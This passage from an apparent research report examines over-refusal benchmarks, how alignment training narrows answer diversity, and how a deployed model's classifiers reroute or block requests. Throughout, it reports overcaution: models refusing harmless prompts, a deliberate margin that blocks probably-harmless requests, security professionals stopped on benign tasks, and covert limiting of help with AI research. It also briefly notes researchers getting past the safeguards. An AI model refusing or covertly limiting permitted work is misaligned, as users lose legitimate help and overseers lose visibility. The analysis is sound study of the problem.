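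An overall refusal rate also doesn't show differences between subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, but 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people. Llama-3-8B rejected a message from someone proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. Refusals like these reduce the range of groups and viewpoints that a model will discuss.

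Al Hasan and Biswas repeated their scoring with a second judge from another model family. The two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The judges' scores differed mainly for responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning.

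The strong agreement between the two judges makes the over-refusal rates more reliable as counts of refusals. It doesn't show that the judges can recognize hedging, because neither had a label for it. Both judges could count a vague but harmless reply to the nurse as safe compliance.

### Older tests are nearly used up

Jordan's August 2026 results show how much commercial models have improved on the older benchmarks. The table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the six models for single requests with no earlier conversation. The rates include only refusals that the model itself wrote.

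| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

On XSTest, these rates amount to between one and seven refusals, so the benchmark barely distinguishes the leading models. A low score is also no longer good evidence of how a model handles harder prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of XSTest prompts but 32.8% of hard OR-Bench prompts and 45.2% of FalseReject prompts. XSTest remains more useful for weaker models, such as the diffusion models that Hazimeh and colleagues used to compare defenses.

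Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but developers can also raise scores by training on a public test. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 250 safe XSTest prompts to train models to over-refuse less, then tested them on XSTest and other prompt sets. The results on the other sets are better evidence that the method works on new requests. We can't tell from Jordan's figures how much of the improvement in commercial models comes from similar training.

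### When a lawyer says she is a lawyer

Benchmark prompts usually contain no information about the user. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested what happens when users state their profession. They gave 1,000 OR-Bench prompts about violence, sex, crime and related subjects to four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. Some prompts began with a statement that the user was a defense lawyer or worked for a national supreme court.

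Both statements significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, while the fourth model, Qwen 3, rarely refused with or without them. In French, the supreme-court statement raised Llama's refusal rate from 17% to 46% and Apertus's from 2% to 25%. In German, Apertus's rate rose only from 2% to 4%, so the size of the effect depended on the language as well as the model.

The team then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Gemma and Qwen refused no more than 0.5% of the paragraphs in any language, even though Gemma had been sensitive to the same statement on OR-Bench.

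These results suggest that a nurse may not always get a better answer by mentioning her job. Zheng and colleagues tested reward models, which score responses, and found that they generally favored compliance when they were given a user's benign motive. Kucherenko and colleagues tested small models that write responses, and their users stated a role but not why they needed the information. The team ran everything locally to keep a provider's filters from affecting the results, so the extra refusals came from the models themselves.

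### Refusing more and judging better

The legal study used only harmless requests, so it can't show whether the professional statements made models more reluctant in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two effects.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals in November 2026. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a system refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. They then calculate two quantities:

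- discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher when the system separates unsafe requests from safe ones more successfully;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is lower when the system refuses more readily.

Suppose a prompt filter blocks 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe but sensitive ones. The developer wants to block 90% of unsafe requests and could either make the filter stricter or improve its scorer.

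| Filter | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Same scorer, stricter threshold | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Better scorer, same criterion | 90% | 4% | 3.00 | 0.22 |

The stricter filter uses the same harm scores with a lower threshold, so it blocks everything it blocked before, plus the requests that scored just below the old threshold. Some of those are unsafe, and others, like the nurse's question, are safe but scored similarly. Lowering the threshold gives the filter no new information for telling them apart, so it can't block a harmful request that scored lower than the nurse's question without blocking the nurse's question too. That would require different scores, which could come from better training data or information about the context.

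The rarer unsafe requests are, the more safe requests a stricter threshold blocks for each additional unsafe one it stops. If 100 out of 10,000 sensitive requests are unsafe, the stricter threshold stops ten more of them but also blocks 990 more safe requests. These figures assume that the scores of safe and unsafe requests follow bell curves of equal width, which is only an approximation for a real filter. Even without that assumption, a stricter threshold can't block fewer safe requests.

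Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, and measured how 13 models responded to the same requests, but they didn't test filters. As the instructions became more explicit and told the models what to do in uncertain cases, the models mainly became more likely to refuse. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, stayed close to 2.4. A model with those average values would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones to refusing 80% and 5.8%.

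The choice of model affected discrimination much more. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for Gemini and the other two leading commercial models are rough because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each on only 28 to 30 requests.

XSTest's original results show that safety instructions can mostly just make a model quicker to refuse, or can also help it separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts and 38% of safe ones, compared with 97.5% and 14% without them. By the same formulas, its d′ fell slightly, from about 3.0 to 2.9, so the instructions almost entirely shifted its threshold for refusing. For Mistral-7B, safety instructions raised refusals from 23.5% to 87.5% on unsafe prompts and from 0.8% to 9.6% on safe ones. Its d′ rose from about 1.7 to 2.5, so it also became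 better at separating the two groups.

Training can produce a similar shift. Lu and colleagues trained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that sounded harmful rose together. By the end, the two larger models refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts and more than 20% of the harmless ones. Lu and colleagues found that a training step on one kind of prompt strongly affects the model's response to the other. They therefore add an earlier training stage that pushes the model's internal representations of the two kinds apart, to try to help the model distinguish them before it learns to refuse.

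Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on how strict this trade-off is. In 2024, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts across 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and concluded that the two failures are largely independent. But that result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which did badly on both. Without it, the correlation in the audit's OR-Bench figures goes from about zero to about −0.4, so the remaining models show a moderate trade-off. Still, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both failures, so developers don't always have to accept one to avoid the other.

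### What a refusal rate leaves out

Most of these benchmarks collect one response per prompt, often with randomness switched off. That can be enough to estimate an overall refusal rate. When Cui and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate on the hard prompts stayed between 95.5% and 96.7%. But a single response can't show whether the model would respond differently if asked again. Jordan sent each refused harmless prompt to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the prompts with enough clear verdicts drew both refusals and other responses. Under a looser rule for disputed labels, the figure was 22% to 34%.

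A count of refusals can't show whether a model's answers are all the same, even with repeated sampling. Röttger and colleagues noticed that nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals used one short apology, while other models often wrote long and varied refusals, but both kinds count the same in the refusal rate.

A benchmark score usually measures a whole system, and few published scores come with a no-filter baseline that would show how much selection contributed. Jordan's study comes closer than most to showing this because it used technical data from the providers to separate refusals the model wrote from requests a provider's classifier stopped.

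Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the combined 23.6%. Reporting only the total could make the model look much more reluctant than it was. But the classifier often acts before the model has written anything, so these data don't show how the model would have answered the blocked prompts. Without the classifier, Opus 5's refusal rate could have been anywhere from 6.2%, if it had answered all of them, to 23.6%, if it had refused them all.

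## How much range is lost in training, before any search

Training may already have made a model's answers more alike, which would leave search with little to narrow. Switching off a filter would not restore the variety lost in training. Several studies find that aligned models give less varied answers than their base models, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to about two thirds, depending on the model and the measure. There is only weak evidence that safety training is the main cause.

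In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues published an early study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. They measured diversity across attempts at one prompt separately from diversity across prompts. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity when models wrote summaries, but made no meaningful difference when they followed general instructions.

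### The same questions before and after alignment

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, March 2026) compared the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B by asking each the same 200 questions ten times. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu then grouped similar answers, so each set of ten could form anywhere from one cluster, if all the answers were alike, to ten, if all were different.

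The base model's ten answers to each question fell into 9.26 clusters on average, compared with 3.58 for the aligned model. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 2 questions (1.0%) with the base model and 57 questions (28.5%) with the aligned model.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as alike. Liu's main method breaks each answer into overlapping pairs of characters, then divides the number of distinct pairs that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Two answers that score 0.4 or more go in the same cluster. If one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, all three go in the same cluster, even if the first and third score below 0.4.

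This method compares wording rather than meaning. It would put "Paracetamol is dangerous in overdose" and "Paracetamol is not dangerous in overdose" in the same cluster, because they share nearly all their character pairs. It could put a correct answer in a different cluster if that answer used the drug's American name, acetaminophen, and a different sentence structure.

Liu also tried methods that compare meaning, and their results differed widely. For the 790 TruthfulQA questions Liu used, the wording method put all of the aligned model's answers to a question in one cluster 40% of the time. A method that compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, did so 79% of the time. Classifiers that check whether two answers imply each other did so for only 6% to 9% of the 200-question subset, since they tend to treat paraphrases with different details as different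 answers.

The measured loss may also depend on answer length. Liu's comparison cut answers off at 40 tokens, or about 27 words. On a smaller set of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single cluster from 32% to 8% and raised the average number of clusters from 3.0 to 8.3. But the paper's abstract gives a share of 33.5% for 200-token answers to 200 questions. Because it is unclear how much of the loss remains in longer answers, the 40-token comparison is safest as evidence about how answers begin.

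Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the aligned model correctly answered ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body. Its answers still varied on what Paul Revere said during his midnight ride, where a popular misquotation differs from the historical record.

Other models lost much less range. The table shows the average number of clusters out of ten and, in brackets, the share of questions with a single cluster. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers.

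| Base model and its aligned version | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 (1.0%) | not published | 3.58 (28.5%) |
| Mistral-7B, aligned as Zephyr | 9.28 (0.0%) | 8.63 (1.5%) | 8.01 (4.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, aligned as Tulu 3 | 9.46 (0.0%) | 9.02 (0.0%) | 9.31 (0.5%) |

Tulu 3 had almost as many clusters as its base model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Alignment therefore does not always cause a large loss of range, at least on this measure, so knowing that a model was aligned is not enough to tell how narrow its responses are.

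### Where in training the loss occurs

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on preferences, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Liu names DPO as the main cause of collapse because Zephyr's single-cluster rate rose most at that stage. But Zephyr lost about as many clusters during supervised fine-tuning (0.65) as during DPO (0.62).

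In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied the question more broadly using Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. The model comes in three lines: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or DPO first. The team sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

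| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training and finished with similar diversity, but they lost it at different points. Karouzos and colleagues link this difference to the training data. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, so it learned a narrow style from the start. Instruct learned from a wider mix of sources. Its developers began its fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. DPO then removed much of what it had regained.

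RL-Zero kept most of its range, but its versions solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think.

On a story-writing task, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a measure of wording alone would not have shown the loss. This may help explain why Tulu 3 showed almost no loss on Liu's wording measure, though nobody has applied both measures to the same set of models and questions.

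Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers, on six tasks where they could check correctness. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. Part of the diversity that training removes therefore consists of wrong answers, and the size of that part depends on the task.

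Think's diversity fell most on tasks where people hold different views or beliefs. It dropped 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA. The measure can't show which views disappeared.

### Losing the response to wording and instructions

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested whether models still respond differently to different wordings, which sampling one prompt repeatedly can't show. They used simple random choices, such as picking a digit from 0 to 9. They introduced the choice in 100 ways, some playful and some formal, and collected 2,000 picks for each in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

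In the base models, the picks depended heavily on the wording of the introduction, so one wording might favor 7 while another favored 1. After supervised fine-tuning, all 100 wordings gave nearly the same spread of picks. That spread closely matched one the base model had already produced for a single wording. Later training mostly concentrated the picks further on the same favorites.

Tulu 3 is the model that kept almost all its sample diversity in Liu's test. Its responses could apparently vary between attempts without depending on how the prompt was worded, although the two studies used very different tasks. If the same happened with sensitive questions, the nurse would gain little by rephrasing hers.

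Users can also ask for a different kind of answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested how well this works as training becomes more one-sided. They trained three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, each toward one end of a scale of cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The training questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options. They tracked the models as the amount of this training increased, rather than comparing the training stages of a commercial model.

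Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the models' default view first. Early in their first pass through the data, they chose the favored side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Only a small share were refusals to follow the instruction.

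Extra training on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability but left the default view mostly in place. A narrow default and an inability to depart from it are therefore separate problems. Dierking and colleagues made their training one-sided on purpose, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in the models people use.

### Similar answers from different companies

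*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a developer could restore much range by drawing candidates from several models or by sending blocked requests to another company's model. The study selected 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and sampled 50 responses to each from 25 leading models.

When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on an embedding scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 with a Qwen model from another Chinese company and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

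A similarity of 0.8 is hard to judge on its own. Responses paired at random across all the requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this is not a proper baseline. Two people describing the same iPhone case would also write similar texts. The phrases that models share are stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both opened a description of such a case with "Elevate your iPhone with our", although the request left them free to begin in many other ways.

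The study did not include matched base models, so it can't separate alignment from pretraining as the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text from each other's models. Jiang and colleagues also filtered out toxic requests, so it would take a separate test to find out whether models from different companies agree as closely on the nurse's question.

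### Whether safety training is the cause

Preference training can narrow a model's range of responses even when safety is not one of its goals. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out what RLHF and DPO would produce if training reached its optimum. For a choice between two responses, the new probability of each is proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that response and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

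Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often and 80% of raters prefer the first. With β = 0.1, training raises those 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the trained model gives the first response more than a million times as often as the second.

A narrow majority of raters can be enough to change which response a model usually gives. If the model answers the nurse directly 75% of the time before training and hedges otherwise, and 60% of raters prefer the hedge, the same formula multiplies the odds of a hedge by about 58, so the trained model would hedge 95% of the time. The raters might prefer the hedge for its tone or length, without considering danger.

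Real training often stops well short of this. Zephyr's developers used β = 0.1, and the model still averaged eight clusters out of ten in Liu's test. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying the majority can help when disagreement among raters is mostly random error, as it seems to be in one widely used set of preferences. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can preserve variety without tying the model more closely to its original behavior.

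Direct comparisons of safety and diversity give mixed results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, September 2025) compares four preference methods, each used to further train the same fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety examples. The table gives results at a temperature of 1. The middle columns show how often each model wrongly answered harmful requests from two datasets. The last two columns show diversity on ordinary instructions, first as an average of three measures and then on an embedding measure alone.

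| Preference training | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Overall diversity | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 91.3% | 0.469 | 0.258 |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.474 | 0.246 |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 0.480 | 0.264 |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.459 | 0.216 |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 0.485 | 0.260 |

PPO, the reinforcement-learning method, cut harmful answers on DataAdvisor from 91% to 2% and slightly increased diversity. KTO improved safety less and reduced diversity of meaning the most. Safety training therefore probably didn't cause most of the narrowing, since the safest models weren't the ones that narrowed the most.

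The experiment started with models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it misses any diversity lost at that stage, where Karouzos and colleagues found the largest losses in Olmo 3. It also measured diversity on ordinary instructions, so the scores could miss a large loss of variety in responses to sensitive ones. Janiak and colleagues saw a hint of such a loss while setting up PPO. Wrongful refusals rose steeply when the model moved too far from its starting point, so they tightened the penalty for moving away.

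Another approach is to remove a finished model's tendency to refuse. Ku, Liu and colleagues did this to three models in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (July 2026) by suppressing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The models played respondents to a Taiwanese election survey. Each received a real person's answers to 28 questions and predicted that person's answers to 14 others. Ku and colleagues divided the spread of the predictions by the spread of the real answers, so a ratio below 1 means the simulated public was too uniform.

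| Model | Spread with refusal intact | Spread with refusal removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 0.90 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.1 |
| Gemma3 27B | 0.67 | 0.45 | −2.3 |

Only gpt-oss became more varied, and its accuracy fell by six points, so some of the extra variety was probably error. Gemma3 became much more uniform. A simple statistical model trained on the same survey, without any safety training, had a ratio of 0.72, which suggests that predicting people from limited information tends to understate their differences.

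These results are evidence against a general rule that refusal training narrows the range of a model's responses. They don't settle the nurse's case, because spread across simulated voters is different from spread across repeated answers to one question. Removing refusal also doesn't undo any other changes from safety training, such as a habit of adding warnings.

### Training that restores variety

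In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues challenged the idea that fine-tuning inherently tends to narrow a model's range of responses. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. If people split evenly between two answers, two people's answers match half the time. If a model always gives one of those answers, its answers always match, so its ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the model varies more than people do.

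Four small aligned models were fine-tuned on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Three started out too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level of variation on all three surveys. In a second experiment, the same models learned from programs that people had written. Two started out too uniform and two too varied, and all four moved toward the human level.

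Fine-tuning on a small amount of data could narrow the range of a model's answers. On a US survey, one model started out giving matching answers about as often as people did. Early in fine-tuning, it gave them 2.2 times as often as people, and it recovered only with more examples.

Enough data helps because, as they show mathematically, the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01 nats, for example, the rates differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely imitates a varied group of people must therefore be about as varied as they are.

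The same reasoning explains the collapse in Olmo 3's Think line, since a model that closely imitates two narrow teachers must become narrow too. It is less reassuring about preference training, where even the ideal result is concentrated on majority choices and more data only brings the model closer to it. To widen a model's answers to questions like the nurse's, a developer would need many good answers from people who know the subject and approach it differently, and these are much harder to collect than survey responses or programs.

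### What search can still change

Search works best when the candidates differ. Janiak and colleagues tested best-of-16 selection on the fine-tuned model, using the same reward model as in their PPO training. On DataAdvisor's harmful requests at a temperature of 0.1, which makes candidates very similar, selection reduced harmful answers only from 91.4% to 88.1%. At a temperature of 1, it reduced them from 91.3% to 73.9%. The model, the reward model and the number of candidates were the same, so the larger effect probably came from the greater variety of candidates.

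Even the larger effect was modest, since the system returned a safe answer for only 26% of prompts. If each candidate had an 8.7% chance of being safe on every prompt, 77% of prompts would have had at least one safe answer among 16 candidates. Either the safe answers were concentrated on a few prompts or the reward model often scored unsafe answers higher. PPO reached 98% because training could make safe answers common where they had been rare.

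Karouzos and colleagues found a similar limit on the benefits of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On a programming test, Think solved 87.7% of problems on a single attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct produced at least one working program for 98.2% of problems and Think for 95.7%. A search that sampled 16 programs and could always identify a working one would therefore do better with Instruct.

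Similar candidates limit how much search can help or harm the nurse. If all 16 candidates name the dangerous drugs, search can't return a refusal, even with a scorer that strongly favors refusals. Nor can it return a direct answer if all 16 hedge, even with a scorer that favors direct answers. Blockwise search reaches this limit early because it draws most of its samples for the opening, where Liu found the aligned Qwen model most repetitive.

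This makes it easy to blame search for losses that happened in training. If a search system built on the aligned Qwen model gave three clusters of answers per question, that would be 6.26 fewer than the base model's 9.26. Training would account for 5.68 of the lost clusters, and search for about 0.6. Only a comparison with the same aligned model, sampled without search, would separate the two effects.

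That comparison can also make a biased scorer look harmless. The model in the preference example answered directly 75% of the time before training and about 5% afterwards. Best-of-4 search with a scorer that always ranks hedges first would cut the original model's direct answers from 75% to 32%, as in the earlier worked example. With the same scorer, search could cut the trained model's direct answers by at most the remaining 5 percentage points, even though the scorer is just as biased.

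Researchers can separate the effects of training and search by testing both the base model and the aligned model, with and without search. This is expensive but possible with open models. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders have access only to the aligned model, often with the developer's filters already in place.

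## What deployed filters do to ordinary requests

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that can narrow what users get without showing them a stock refusal. Separate classifiers check each request, and when they flag one, an older model usually answers it. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but at launch it affected almost every question about biology. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and measure how often the filters act, not how varied the answers are.

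### Another model's answer

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations. On the launch page, Anthropic lists three subjects that trigger Fable's new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 adds a fourth, the development of frontier AI models. At launch, the apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and notified the user.

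The nurse's question about painkillers would probably have gone to Opus. She could still have received a direct answer that named paracetamol, and the answers to ten attempts would have varied as much as Opus's normally do. Rerouting replaces one model's range of answers with another's, so it doesn't produce templated responses unless the second model does.

She would have lost answers that only Fable could write. For a question this simple, the loss might be small, especially since Jiang and colleagues found that leading models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. The loss matters more for difficult work. Anthropic reports in the later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of cybersecurity ability, so Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

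What happens to a flagged request also depends on how someone uses the model. Users can turn off automatic switching, according to an Anthropic help page. The system card describes what developers get through the API, which connects the model to their own software.

| Where the request comes from | What happens if a classifier flags it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps, default setting | Opus answers, with a notice | Fable's answer |
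| Anthropic's apps, switching turned off | The conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model | An immediate answer |
| API, default setting | The request fails, with a reason code | Any answer, unless the developer has arranged a fallback |
| API, fallback turned on | A model chosen by the developer answers | Fable's answer |

The same classifier decision can therefore give one nurse a full answer from Opus and another no answer. A hospital's own chatbot might respond to every blocked API request with the same two-sentence apology, but that template would come from the hospital's software.

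Anthropic's developer guide distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals. The API labels both as refusals, but it also reports which classifier caused a block.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic at first covertly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. Requests about AI development now go to Opus as well.

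In an apology quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it chose invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company expected that they would have to be broader and would catch more harmless requests. But users can't appeal filtering they don't know about, and a researcher testing a covertly limited model might blame its training for the weaker answers.

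### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of Fable's false positives are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the classifiers block even though the company believes they are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. If someone fools the classifiers slightly, the request that gets through will usually be a harmless one from inside the margin.

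In signal detection terms, the margin is a stricter threshold. Anthropic set a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, saying that a cautious filter allowed it to release the model's other abilities sooner.

A later Anthropic post on the cybersecurity safeguards divides requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block;
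- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, where a professional attacks a system to find its weaknesses, which they should also block for general users;
- low-risk dual use, such as testing encryption protocols, much of which they block as part of the margin;
- benign uses, such as debugging, secure coding, malware analysis and responding to an attack, which they should normally allow.

Security professionals soon reported blocks in the last category. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said just asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use.

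These complaints are good evidence that the filter sometimes stopped ordinary work. They can't show how often, because people whose requests went through had little reason to post. The two specialists also work in the field the classifiers target, so their experience would be a poor guide to what happens to a novelist or an accountant.

The filter became stricter in one respect soon after launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access on June 12. When Fable returned on July 1, a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

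Those extra false positives may have come with little direct protection. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Closing the gap may still have been worthwhile if the technique could have led to something worse. The published account doesn't include the number of additional harmless requests blocked, so outsiders can't weigh them against the benefit.

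Rerouting also affected independent evaluations of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. The share of prompts sent to Opus varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. A score published for Fable could therefore partly or entirely reflect Opus's performance.

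### What "under 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure describes real use, unlike over-refusal benchmarks. The share of sessions that did involve a fallback isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag. It also leaves out harmful requests that they missed.

An average over all sessions can also hide one group's near-total loss of access to Fable. Suppose that 3% of sessions concern biology and that the classifiers flag 95% of those. Biology then adds about 2.9 percentage points to the overall rate, so the overall rate can still be below 5%. Biologists would hardly ever reach Fable, even though most other users would never see a fallback.

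Flag rates also differ greatly between requests and sessions, because a low rate per request can interrupt a noticeable share of long sessions. If a classifier has a 0.05% chance of flagging each request, and a long coding session contains 100 requests, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9%. This calculation assumes that flags are independent, but real sessions often stay on one subject, so flags would cluster. A single interruption may affect one minor step or the whole task.

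### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Anthropic has published figures on how often earlier filters refuse requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of production traffic.

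The later version saves computation by checking every exchange with a lightweight classifier and passing only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has a similar design. A probe examines the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate language model reviews whatever the probe flags. But the earlier rates don't apply to Fable, because its classifiers cover far more subjects and have a much wider safety margin.

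Most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless even if the filter rarely makes mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged requests that are harmless is f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + dπ].

The table applies this to a million requests, assuming the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The two false-positive rates are close to the published refusal rates, but the shares of harmful requests are invented for the example.

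| Harmful requests | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Share of flagged requests that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 95 | 4,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 950 | 3,996 | 81% |
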